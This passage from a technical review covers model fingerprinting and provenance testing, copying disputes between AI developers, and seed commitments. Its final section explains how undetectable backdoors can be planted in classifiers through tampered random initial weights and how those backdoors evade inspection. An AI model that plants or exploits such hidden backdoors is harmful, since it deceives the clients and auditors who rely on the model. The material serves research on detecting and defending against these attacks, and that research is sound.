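The test can detect a correlation of only 0.006 because it averages over many dimensions. With 10,000 random inputs, the Kendall correlation between two unrelated lists typically differs from zero by about 0.0067, so a correlation of 0.006 would be undetectable in a single dimension. Averaging over 50 independent dimensions reduces the typical error to 0.0067/√50, or about 0.0009, which is less than a sixth of 0.006. With only 100 inputs, the error of the average would be almost 0.01, too large to detect the same correlation. A small p-value can therefore reflect a large number of inputs rather than a strong resemblance.

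### Four seeds after 10 billion tokens

Tong and colleagues trained small Llama-style models from four seeds on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 10 billion tokens. All four saw the same text in the same order. They then compared each trained model with its own untrained version and with the untrained version from another seed. Their t-tests gave these p-values:

| Seed of the trained model | Own start, token scores | Own start, hidden state | Other seed, token scores | Other seed, hidden state |
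|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.0033 | 0.00000002 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 123 | 0.0021 | 0.000007 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1000 | 0.0024 | 0.0006 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| 2000 | 0.0056 | 0.0000000004 | 0.95 | 0.035 |

The test identified the correct seed in all four cases. It did so again with four models in the style of Qwen, Alibaba's family of language models, where the hidden-state p-values for the correct seed were all below 10⁻¹². The controls were trained on the same text in the same order, so shared data can't explain the result.

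These comparisons also allow a check that doesn't depend on the table of random numbers. For hidden states, all eight p-values for the right seed are lower than all eight for a wrong one. If the seed made no difference, this would happen about once in 12,870 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent because they reuse some of the same models, but the separation is still good evidence that the seed leaves a trace.

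### Are the p-values too small?

The exact p-values are less reliable than the ranking. Three of the eight hidden-state controls had p-values below 0.05 (0.035, 0.036 and 0.026). A well-calibrated test would produce 0.4 such values on average, and three or more only about 0.6% of the time if the comparisons were independent. No control had a p-value below the threshold of 0.01, but eight controls are far too few to establish that false alarms occur in only 1% of cases.

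The random tables may be too simple a substitute for real models, because their columns are independent, whereas a network's output dimensions can rise and fall together. If they do, the 50 correlations contain less information than 50 independent ones would. For example, if the errors in the correlations were correlated with one another at 0.2, the typical error of their average would be 3.3 times as large, and an average of 0.006 would be less than two typical errors from zero.

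Li and colleagues defend the substitute by citing their result for untrained models, where about 2,500 pairs gave a bell curve around zero. This supports centring the baseline on zero, but it doesn't show that the dimensions of a single pair vary independently. The test also has to work on trained models, whose outputs have a different structure.

The results are noisy too. Tong and colleagues compare the untrained Qwen-style models with seeds 42 and 2000 twice, once in each order. The order shouldn't matter, but the hidden-state p-values are 0.45 and 0.13, even though each is an average over ten trials. A more convincing baseline would come from training many small models and counting how often a wrong seed scores as high as the right one.

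### Small models and a trained Llama 2

The models trained from scratch have 12 layers. If they are as wide as the similar model that Li and colleagues describe, they have about 130 million weights, so ten billion tokens is about 75 tokens per weight, compared with almost 300 for Llama-2-7B. This difference could matter because well-tuned weight decay leaves far less of the initial weights when there are more tokens per weight.

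Tong and colleagues also ran the test on models with 7 billion weights, comparing Llama-2-7B with five models that other developers had trained further from it:

| Model | Further training | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-finance-7B | 5 million tokens | 10⁻⁴¹ |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 370 million | 10⁻⁹⁶ |
| WizardMath-7B | 1.8 billion | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| Meditron-7B | 48 billion | 0.0005 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 500 billion | 0.002 |

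All five models started from Llama 2's trained weights, so a positive result can't separate traces of its random initialization from traces of its pretraining. The same applies to a larger benchmark of 58 models, because all the derived models in it also came from trained ones. On that benchmark, a model derived from a given model scored higher than an unrelated one about 99% of the time.

The two longest runs suggest that traces of a model's earlier weights may be hard to detect after long training. CodeLlama was compared with a trained checkpoint, and its further training was only a quarter as long as Llama 2's pretraining, yet its p-value was already close to the threshold. A trace of Llama 2's untrained weights would have had to survive the full 2 trillion tokens. Checking for one would require those weights, but the evidence gives little reason to expect that this test would detect it.

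A further experiment with the small models has the same limitation. Tong and colleagues took the seed-1000 model, already trained on web text, and trained it further on either children's stories or computer code. The hidden-state test linked both resulting models to the web-trained model with p-values below 10⁻⁶⁸, and gave p-values above 0.7 for models that started from seed 123 and had the same further training. Several existing methods based on weights or internal representations failed on the code version. A test that still works after such retraining is useful for tracing descent, since a thief could retrain a stolen model on very different data.

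In the conference version, Tong and colleagues make a more modest claim about the size of the effect, calling the biases "weak in magnitude". They also report that the method works on "large-scale pretraining trajectories", which would resolve much of the doubt about scale if those trajectories begin with untrained weights rather than an early checkpoint.

SeedPrints does not seem to have been independently replicated yet. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) cites it as a method that traces models to their random initialization, but doesn't test it. A replication would take fairly few resources, because the most important experiment needs only small models and their saved initial weights.

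### What a correlation of 0.006 amounts to

For data that follow a bell curve, a Kendall correlation of 0.006 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.009. The square of that, less than 0.01%, is the share of variation in one set of values that the other can predict. Someone who knew exactly how the untrained model scored a token on random inputs could therefore predict almost nothing about how the trained model would score it.

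This tiny correlation was measured in the models' responses to random tokens. The trace could be weaker on real text, where training shapes predictions far more directly, or stronger in some rare situations that training never covered. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured whether the trace changes a fact, a choice or a refusal in an ordinary answer. The experiments support the claim that the seed leaves a detectable pattern, but they don't show that it gives a model a lasting character.

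### Telling models apart by their text

Suzuki and colleagues used ordinary generated text, which makes their results more relevant to what a user sees. They gave each model the first 50 characters of many web pages and let it continue the text. They then trained classifiers on up to a million examples per model to guess which model had written a text. One classifier used only token frequencies, and the other was a pretrained transformer.

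They first compared six public models with about 7 billion weights each and different training data. For the controlled comparisons, they trained their own models on 100 billion tokens of the same educational web text. These models had 1 billion weights, except in the comparisons that varied model size.

| Difference between the models | Token frequencies | Transformer classifier | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
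| Developer, training data and recipe | 49.2% | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Number of weights | 39.0% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Strength of weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights and data order | 44.5% | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% | 33.3% |

When the models differed only in their initial weights, the better classifier identified the right one 399 times in 1,000, compared with 333 for guessing. This difference is much more tangible than a correlation of 0.006, but a reader would still be unlikely to notice it. Data order had a larger effect. When Suzuki and colleagues changed the order but kept the initial weights, a classifier using only token frequencies was about as accurate as when they changed both.

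From this they conclude that initialization does not affect word frequencies, but their results show that it does, though less than the data order does. When only the initial weights differed, the frequency classifier scored 38.0%, almost five points above chance. With 10,000 test texts, that gap is far too large to be an accident.

The classifier has no access to the untrained models, so this result shows that the initialization makes a difference but doesn't show that any of it persists. A small difference at the start may simply have led training in different directions, as in the experiments by Kwok and colleagues.

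A useful control would be to train several models from the same initial weights with the same data order. Rounding in parallel computation can vary slightly between runs, so the models may not end up identical. If a classifier could also tell these models apart, at least part of the 39.9% would come from training's general sensitivity to small differences rather than from the random initial weights.

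Suzuki and colleagues also extended training from 100 billion tokens to 1 trillion, and found that text from models trained on the same data became harder to tell apart as training went on. This would be expected if the models gradually approach the same distribution of text. The result is evidence against the idea that the seed gives a model a distinctive style that persists through long training. It doesn't contradict Tong and colleagues, because models can write more alike while each keeps a faint correlation with its own initialization.

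### Shared data and shared weights

Other work suggests that training data shape a model's outputs much more than its initial weights do. Wu and colleagues gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared the 20 most likely next tokens from a layer near the end of each model. For each pair of models, they divided the number of shared tokens by the number of distinct tokens across the two lists, then subtracted the overlap between answers to unrelated prompts.

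The comparison included Pythia, a family of models of different sizes that share the same training data, in the same order, but no weights.

| Relationship between two models | Average overlap after correction |
|---|---|
| Same data, no shared weights | 0.35 |
| One trained further from the other | 0.33 |
| No known relationship | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their training data were therefore about as similar as a model and its own starting checkpoint. The first two averages come from just three pairs each, but models that other organizations trained on the same data also had high overlaps with Pythia. The similarity appeared early in training. Two Pythia models already had an overlap of 0.25 after 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training, although they could answer only about 2% of the factual prompts.

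Wu and colleagues found no effect of data order on these overlaps. Before correction, the overlaps with the same order and with different orders were nearly identical (0.462 and 0.463). Suzuki and colleagues detected an effect of order, but they had up to a million texts per model instead of 250 prompts. They also looked at full passages of generated text, where small differences in probability can add up over hundreds of tokens.

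The influence of the data is strong enough to recognize without prior exposure to the model. *Measuring Fingerprints* gave text generated by language models to a classifier that could tell several web datasets apart.

*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that the classifier could recognize the training dataset surprisingly well from this text, even though it had learned only from the original web pages.

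Models can also be distinguishable when they share both their random initialization and their pretraining. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) distinguished text from different LoRA adaptations of one base model. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. The differences became harder to detect when the researchers altered the wording, but a substantial signal remained. A classifier that can tell two models apart by their writing therefore can't show that they began from different seeds.

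## Comparing weights to establish where a model came from

Similar outputs are weak evidence that one model was copied from another, because two models trained on the same text can give answers as similar as those of a model and its fine-tuned descendant. The order of the hidden units in the weights is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the models learned.

### Four units in 24 possible orders

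Suppose the four hidden units in a layer of model A have learned to respond to dates, names, computer code and questions, in that order. (Units in real models are rarely this easy to interpret.) If someone fine-tunes A to make model B, the units change a little, but each unit in B still resembles the unit in the same position in A.

Now suppose B started from its own random weights and trained on the same text as A. It might learn to detect the same four things, but the text doesn't determine where each detector ends up. B could have them in any of 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, all equally likely, so the chance that all four are in the same positions as A's is 1/24, or about 4%.

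The test that Zhu and colleagues designed pairs units by similarity, but its p-value depends only on whether the paired units are in the same position in both models, not on how similar they are. Shared training data can make the units of two models more alike without putting similar units in the same positions.

Four units are too few for strong evidence. If two neighbouring units swap places, the Spearman correlation is still 0.8, and 4 of the 24 possible orders give a correlation at least that high. But ten units have 3,628,800 possible orders. Each MLP block in Llama-2-7B has 11,008 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits.

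With so many units, even a slight tendency to line up is conspicuous. If 5% of the units still pair with their own counterparts and the rest pair at random, the Spearman correlation r is about 0.05. Zhu and colleagues convert it to a p-value through

t = r √((h − 2) / (1 − r²))

where h is the number of units. Here t is 5.25, and chance would produce a value that high about once in 13 million times.

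The p-values from the model's 32 blocks can then be combined, because the order of the units in one block is independent of the order in another. Fisher's method does this by adding up their logarithms. If every block had a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable for a single block, the combined p-value would be about 0.00000002.

### Why the p-values are exact

Most methods for tracing models need a collection of unrelated models to measure how much similarity arises by chance. Zhu and colleagues can calculate this without such a collection if two assumptions hold for one of the two models being compared.

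The initialization must treat all the hidden units in a layer alike, so that any reordering of the units' initial weights is as likely as the original. The usual random draws satisfy this. Training must also treat the units alike, so that starting with them in a different order would produce the same network with its units in that order. SGD and Adam meet this requirement because they apply the same rule to every weight, regardless of position. A learning rate that depended on a unit's position would violate it. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, breaks the symmetry for any particular choice of units, but Zhu and colleagues extend their proof to training that is symmetrical on average.

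Under these assumptions, every order of A's finished units is equally likely. If B's weights are independent of A's, they contain no information about A's order, so B's units can match A's positions only by chance. This holds however B was trained, so a developer who knows how its own model was made can test a competitor's model without trusting the competitor's account of how it was trained.

The same reasoning can calibrate other measures of similarity. Researchers can shuffle A's units at random many times, recalculate the measure for each shuffled copy, and see where the original ranks. Earlier researchers had dismissed the plain distance between two models' weights because some related models were farther apart than some unrelated ones. But comparing that distance with the distances for 99 shuffled copies reliably separated related pairs from unrelated ones. With 99 copies, the p-value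 can't go below 0.01, because the original can at best rank first out of 100.

"Independent" here refers only to the random initial weights. A model that starts from new random weights and learns from another model's outputs is therefore independent of it, even if the other model's license forbids such training. Two developers who used the same code, architecture and seed would start with the same weights without either copying the other. This is conceivable, since many people choose 42 as their seed, but the code would have to draw all the weights in exactly the same way. A positive result shows that two models have a common starting point, but not how that came about.

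### All 69 related pairs found

Zhu and colleagues tested 21 public models with the architecture of Llama-7B, which make 210 pairs. In 69 of these pairs, public documentation shows that the models are related, and the test gave extremely small p-values for all 69. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Compared with | Related? | p-value from weights | p-value from hidden-unit activity |
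|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama-7B | No | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | No | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | No | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-7B-v1.5 | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| CodeLlama-7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Llemma-7B | Yes | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ | Below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The smallest values are at the limit of what the computer's number format can hold. Llemma, a model for mathematics, is the hardest case because it had trained on 750 billion tokens since Llama 2, more than a third as many as Llama 2's own pretraining. SeedPrints, by contrast, barely detected the link between CodeLlama and Llama 2. Comparing ordinary outputs is even less reliable, since CodeLlama's predictions differed more from Llama 2's than those of the unrelated model Amber did.

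Among models with 70 billion weights, the test linked Llama 2 to Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, again with a p-value at the limit. For two unrelated models of the same architecture, Llama-3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, the p-values were 0.57 and 0.54. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't tell which of two related models came from the other, or whether both came from a third. Inferring that Miqu came from Llama 2 requires other information.

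The main control for false alarms is the pair of 7-billion-weight OLMo models, which were trained from different random weights on the same data in different orders. The test of hidden-unit activity, like the test of weights, correctly gave no evidence that the two were related, with p-values between 0.12 and 0.48. The last checkpoint came after 18 billion tokens, fewer than three per weight, but the guarantee against false alarms doesn't depend on the length of training.

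Like other results from fine-tuned models, these don't show how much of the random initialization survives pretraining. Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model would match unit for unit even if pretraining had changed every unit beyond recognition. The initialization decided each unit's position, but pretraining made the units distinctive enough to recognize after fine-tuning.

### Matching the units twice

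Someone can hide a copied model by changing its weights so that the network computes the same function but the weights no longer match the original's position by position. The simple test then misses the copy, so Zhu and colleagues designed a more robust one.

The test relies on the structure of the MLP blocks in many language models. Each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, which produce a "gate" signal and an "up" signal, and the block multiplies the two signals together. The two sets of weights have to stay together, because pairing one unit's gate signal with another unit's up signal would change the result. The test therefore matches the units of the two models by their gate signals, matches them again by their up signals, and checks whether the two matchings agree.

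For example, the gate signals might pair units 1, 2, 3 and 4 of one model with units 3, 1, 4 and 2 of the other. The Spearman correlation between this pairing and the original order is 0, so the simple test would detect no relationship. But if the up signals also give 3, 1, 4, 2, the two matchings agree perfectly. In unrelated models, the two matchings should be uncorrelated.

This test also gave near-zero values for all 69 related pairs. For the 141 unrelated pairs, its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as proper p-values would be, but there is no proof that this always holds. The 141 pairs come from a much smaller number of separately trained base models, so they amount to far fewer than 141 independent checks.

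To simulate a determined attempt to hide copying, Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, which is derived from Llama 2, and replaced its MLP blocks one at a time. They made each replacement twice as wide as the original, gave it new random weights, and trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the original's outputs. The test still linked every replacement to the corresponding block in Llama 2.

This makes the test hard to evade, but it also shows that the test doesn't measure only common initialization. The replacement blocks had none of the original block's weights and had learned only to compute the same function. Two models that independently learned very similar functions might therefore match too. On the two OLMo models, the robust test gave 0.81, 0.44, 0.34 and 0.03 as training went on. One value that low among four isn't surprising, but the steady fall is a reason to repeat the comparison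 on models trained for much longer.

The robust test can also compare models with different architectures. GPT-2's MLP blocks have no gates, so Zhu and colleagues trained a gated MLP to imitate the first block of each model and compared these gated MLPs instead. The test gave a value of 3 × 10⁻⁶¹ for GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version of it, and 0.36 for GPT-2 and its separately trained predecessor, GPT.

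Comparing weights can also show which parts of a model someone reused. Meta said it made Llama-3.2-3B by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, or removing some of its weights. Zhu and colleagues compared each of the larger model's 32 blocks with each of the smaller model's 28 and kept the matches with p-values below 0.0001. Chance alone would produce about 0.09 such matches in 896 comparisons. The results indicated which blocks Meta had kept. They also showed that the 8,192 hidden units remaining in the first block came from throughout the original 14,336, rather than being the first 8,192.

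### Other passive fingerprints

Many other methods look for an identifying property that nobody put into the model on purpose. They differ in which rewrites of the weights they still work after and in what they can reveal about the random initialization.

HuRef, which Boyi Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, compares products of certain weight matrices. Some ways of rewriting a model's weights change the individual matrices but cancel out in the product, so HuRef withstands them. Zhu and colleagues found other rewrites that it doesn't withstand. HuRef also gives a similarity score without a p-value.

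REEF, published by Jie Zhang and colleagues in 2025, compares internal activity instead of weights. It runs both models on the same inputs and uses a measure called centered kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model, one makes a table K of the similarities between its internal responses to every pair of inputs, then subtracts the averages. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

CKA = (K₁ · K₂) / (‖K₁‖ ‖K₂‖)

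Another method makes a table for each model of how similar its responses to different inputs are, then scores how similar the two models' tables are. Reordering a model's hidden units doesn't change its table, and the models can have different widths. But two models that learned to group inputs in the same way will have similar tables even if they share no weights, so the score should be compared with the scores of separately trained models.

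Several newer methods build on these ideas:

| Method | What it compares |
|---|---|
| *SELF* | Singular values and eigenvalues of attention matrices |
| *FNF* | Patterns of internal activity on the same inputs |
| *AttnDiff* | How attention changes when one word of a prompt changes |
| He and colleagues | Spectra (such as singular values) of weight matrices |

*FNF* (2026) is designed for copied models that someone enlarged with new layers or wider MLP blocks before training them further. *AttnDiff* (2026) subtracts the attention patterns for two versions of a prompt, keeps the three largest singular values for each attention head, and compares models with CKA. *SELF* (2025) uses attention matrices partly because normalization layers have too few parameters to make a good fingerprint. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He,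 Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that spectral fingerprints clearly separated related from unrelated models and stayed stable under fine-tuning, pruning and quantization (storing the weights with fewer bits).

Singular values don't depend on the order of a matrix's rows or columns, so a spectral fingerprint survives reordering but lacks the positional information that makes Zhu and colleagues' p-values exact. An untrained network's singular values also contain almost no information about its seed, because large random matrices with the same shape and scale have nearly the same singular values. The distinctive features of a trained model's spectrum must therefore have developed during training. The random initial weights may have influenced those features, but the fingerprint doesn't preserve the initial weights.

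The most informative control for any of these methods is a pair of models with the same architecture, data and recipe but different seeds. If such a pair scores as high as a model and its fine-tuned version, the method detects shared training rather than shared weights.

Image generators provide a partial control of this kind. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) identified generators from sets of their images. Playground v2 has the same architecture as the image generator SDXL, but its developers trained it from scratch. Its fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of two older model families, so sharing an architecture didn't produce a shared fingerprint. The method attributed 551 of 576 image sets from lightly modified models to the right base model, but only 1 of 360 sets from models with heavy style fine-tuning. The paper also cites work from 2019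 that distinguished image generators differing only in their training seed.

The text a model produces can identify known models quite well but is less useful for establishing parentage. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) picked the right one of 115 language models 81% of the time by comparing sampled answers with stored ones, and 90% of the time with a trained classifier. Every model tested was on the list of candidates. Wu and colleagues tried the harder task of finding the parents of five models that DeepSeek had made by training existing models on the outputs of its R1 model. The true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four, behind a close relative of the parent.

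### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of deriving its language model Pangu Pro MoE from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The accusation was based on a simple fingerprint. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculated the standard deviation of the weights in each of four attention matrices in every layer, which gave four curves per model showing how the spread of the weights changes with depth. They rescaled each curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then calculated the correlation between the two models' curves.

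The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.87, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.97, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs among 12 models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that models known to be related have similar curves. One of these models was a Qwen model that Alibaba had made by "upcycling", or converting an ordinary model into a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. The researchers concluded that Huawei had probably upcycled Qwen2.5-14B in the same way.

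The correlation of 0.927 is striking, but it doesn't establish copying. The known cases show that the curve can survive fine-tuning and upcycling, but not how often separately trained models have similar curves. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, which Yoon and colleagues themselves describe as natural variation among models with a common training method, and 0.927 is not far above that range. Their set of models includes no pair with the same size and recipe but different seeds.

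This fingerprint doesn't depend on the random draw either. The recipe sets the standard deviation of the initial weights, and in a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights the seed changes it by only about 0.02%, so differences between layers must come from the recipe, the architecture or training. Yoon and colleagues call the probability of such a match arising independently "extremely low", but they don't calculate it. They also present the case as proof that the fingerprint survives the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported, but this assumes that Pangu came from Qwen.

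Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on July 5, a day after HonestAGI posted its analysis. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025), the lab said that it had developed and trained Pangu independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips, and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models".

HonestAGI also pointed to a 2024 copyright notice from the Qwen team in Huawei's released code (Zhang, 2025). Huawei replied that it strictly followed open-source licenses. The notice suggests that Huawei used some of Alibaba's code, but a developer can use another company's code and still train its own weights.

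HonestAGI later deleted its analysis from the code-sharing site GitHub, but an archived copy remained, according to The Decoder. When the news site VOI published *Huawei Denies Model AI Pangu Plagiarizing Alibaba's Qwen*, Alibaba had not commented and it was unclear who was behind HonestAGI. The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. Testing whether the two models' units match by position would be more informative than comparing their standard deviations, and Zhu and colleagues have already used their method on attention matrices.

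### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

A similar accusation in South Korea was discredited within three days. Upstage had developed Solar Open 100B for a government project that required participants to train their models from scratch. On January 1, 2026, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of the startup Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived it from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the weights in the two models' normalization layers.

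These weights usually start at 1, whatever the seed, and mostly stay positive during training. Two lists of positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if they are otherwise unrelated. If both lists have mean m and standard deviation s, the expected cosine is about

m² / (m² + s²)

Two independent lists of weights, each with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, have a cosine similarity of about 0.96. Subtracting each list's mean before calculating the cosine corrects for this and gives the Pearson correlation.

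Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* did this and withdrew the original technical argument. It added two comparisons that the accusation had lacked, one with a model known to descend from GLM and one with an unrelated model from Microsoft. These are the results for the layer in which each pair had the highest cosine:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
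| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and its fine-tuned version, INTELLECT-3 | About 1.0 | About 1.0 |
| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

Each layer has 4,096 of these weights, so the correlation between two unrelated lists would typically be about 0.016 above or below zero. Solar Open and GLM were therefore no more alike than chance would predict. Layers in the same position had an average cosine similarity of 0.950, barely higher than the 0.940 for layers in different positions.

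The low correlation removes the evidence for copying, but it doesn't prove that Upstage trained its model from scratch. INTELLECT-3 had only been fine-tuned, which left most of its normalization weights unchanged in the deeper layers. Much longer training than that might lower the correlation between a model and its true parent. Someone could also alter these few weights deliberately. Sionic AI itself concludes that comparing normalization weights isn't enough to show where a model came from, and recommends HuRef and REEF.

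Upstage's own records were more persuasive. On January 2, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, with around 2,000 watching online, according to Digital Today. Kim also pointed out that the disputed weights made up about 0.0004% of the model. Ko apologized the next day for publishing the claim before checking it further.

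*National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* describes a separate allegation about the same government project, backed by stronger numbers. It concerns the image-processing component of a model from the South Korean company Naver. The component's values had a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9% with those of the corresponding component in Alibaba's Qwen. A common default value can't explain such a high Pearson correlation, so if the numbers are right, the two components almost certainly share trained weights. This wouldn't show that Naver had copied the language model attached to the component.

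### Records that commit to a seed

Upstage could defend itself because it had kept its training records. But when a company releases its records only after an accusation, outsiders have to trust that nobody altered them. A cryptographic commitment made before training would remove much of this need.

A commitment uses a hash, a short string calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash under a modern method such as SHA-256. A developer can publish the hash with a date, keep the file private, and reveal it later to prove that it existed on that date.

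In *RAFP*, Tsai, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose a way for a developer to claim a model as its own. Without changing the model's weights, they search for very unlikely prompts to which it gives a consistent response. Fine-tuning data rarely resemble such prompts, so the model's descendants tend to keep the responses. The developer publishes hashes of the prompts and responses before releasing the model, and reveals some of them if a suspected copy appears. A developer accused of copying instead needs to prove where its own model started, and can commit to the seed for that purpose.

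The procedure could work like this:

1. Before training, the developer writes a record with the seed, the initialization code, the architecture and the order of the training data. It adds a long random number, because otherwise someone might recover the seed by trying every possibility. It then publishes the hash of the record.
2. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals and publishes their hashes as they are made.
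3. If a dispute arises, an auditor receives the files and checks them against the published hashes.
4. The auditor generates the initial weights from the seed and compares them with the first checkpoint.
5. The auditor repeats short stretches of training between checkpoints and checks that the results agree.

The fourth step rules out initial weights copied from a trained model. A 64-bit seed can produce at most 2⁶⁴ different sets of initial weights, a tiny fraction of the possible values for billions of weights, so nobody could realistically find a seed that generates a trained model's weights.

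The fifth step connects the random start with the finished model. Without it, a developer could commit to a genuine seed, abandon that run and release a copied model. The auditor needn't repeat the whole run. If 300 of 1,000 stretches of training between checkpoints were false, checking ten at random would have a 97% chance of exposing at least one. If only one stretch were false, ten random checks would find it 1% of the time. But that stretch would have to contain the entire jump to the copied weights, and the auditor could spot it by measuring the distance between neighbouring checkpoints.

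Because of rounding, repeating the training may not give exactly the same numbers, so the auditor has to allow for small differences. The auditor also has to keep the repeated stretches short, especially early in training, when runs are most sensitive to small differences.

The saved initial weights would also let an auditor directly measure how much of the random initialization survived training, which is impossible for most released models.

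A developer that makes a commitment before training can still try many seeds in advance and choose one with a property it wants. To prevent this, the developer can commit to the code first and then take the seed from an unpredictable public source of randomness, such as a later lottery draw.

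## Backdoors planted through the initial random weights

A developer who controls a network's random initial weights may be able to plant a backdoor through them, a hidden property that lets someone with secret knowledge control the model's output on chosen inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that this is possible for some simple networks. In their proof, the developer runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

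The motivating example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back, but those checks provide little information about rare inputs. A dishonest company could sell applicants a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, such as different final digits in the amount requested.

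### What the inspector is allowed to see

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as two procedures. The first trains a model and produces a secret key. The second uses the key to alter an input slightly so that the model's answer flips.

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient inspector can distinguish the models this procedure produces from honestly trained ones. An inspector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. If a coin toss decides which kind of model the inspector receives, random guessing is correct half the time, and any advantage the inspector has over that must shrink faster than every power of 1/n.

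A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an inspector who can only submit inputs and look at the outputs can't tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it must hold even when the inspector also has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. In both cases the backdoored model must be about as accurate as the honestly trained one, or an accuracy test would expose it.

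Goldwasser and colleagues show that any classifier can be given a black-box undetectable backdoor based on digital signatures. Only the holder of a private key can produce a valid signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The backdoored model behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature, so an inspector who only tries inputs will practically never trigger it. But someone who reads the weights may well find the signature check. The developer can add this backdoor to a finished model, so it doesn't depend on the random initialization.

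### Tampering only with the random draw

The white-box result concerns random Fourier features, a kind of random-feature model. Each unit in the frozen first layer multiplies the input by random weights and takes the cosine of the result. The output layer sums the cosines using learned weights, and the sign of the sum determines whether the output is yes or no.

In the backdoored version, the first layer's weights look like ordinary draws from a bell curve but have a hidden relationship to a secret vector. Adding that vector to an input shifts every cosine by almost exactly half a turn, which reverses the cosine's sign. The output is a weighted sum of these cosines, so its sign reverses too, whatever weights the output layer has learned. The developer therefore doesn't need to interfere with the training.

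The proof of undetectability assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Anyone who could efficiently tell the tampered weights from untampered ones could also efficiently solve these problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The result holds even if the client sees the random numbers that the developer used. For inputs with a million coordinates, the theorem allows a secret vector that changes only 100 of them. A second construction, for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse pattern in noisy data.

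Anyone who sees an input and its altered version can recover the key by subtracting one from the other, then apply it to any other input. The signature backdoor doesn't have this weakness, because a signature for one input doesn't help anyone produce a signature for another.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the random-feature version with ordinary numerical software. Their main model, with 64 inputs and 1,200 random units, was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The secret key flipped 87% of the model's predictions at first, and 99.8% after they tightened one setting. Six statistical checks of the weights and outputs showed no significant difference from a clean model.

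This shows the mechanism works, but passing six general-purpose tests is much weaker evidence than a proof about all efficient tests. The lattice assumption concerns what happens as the secret vector gets longer, and Collins and colleagues say they chose their sizes for convenience. Nobody has shown that the problem is hard when the secret vector has only ten nonzero coordinates, as it does in their main model.

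This backdoor also may not be very useful. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) note that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work better than the key, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. In the experiment by Collins and colleagues, for example, a random fake key flipped 49% of predictions. If different fake keys act independently, trying ten of them would flip a given prediction about 99.9% of the time, so the real key would save an attacker only a few attempts.

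### Would training remove the backdoor?

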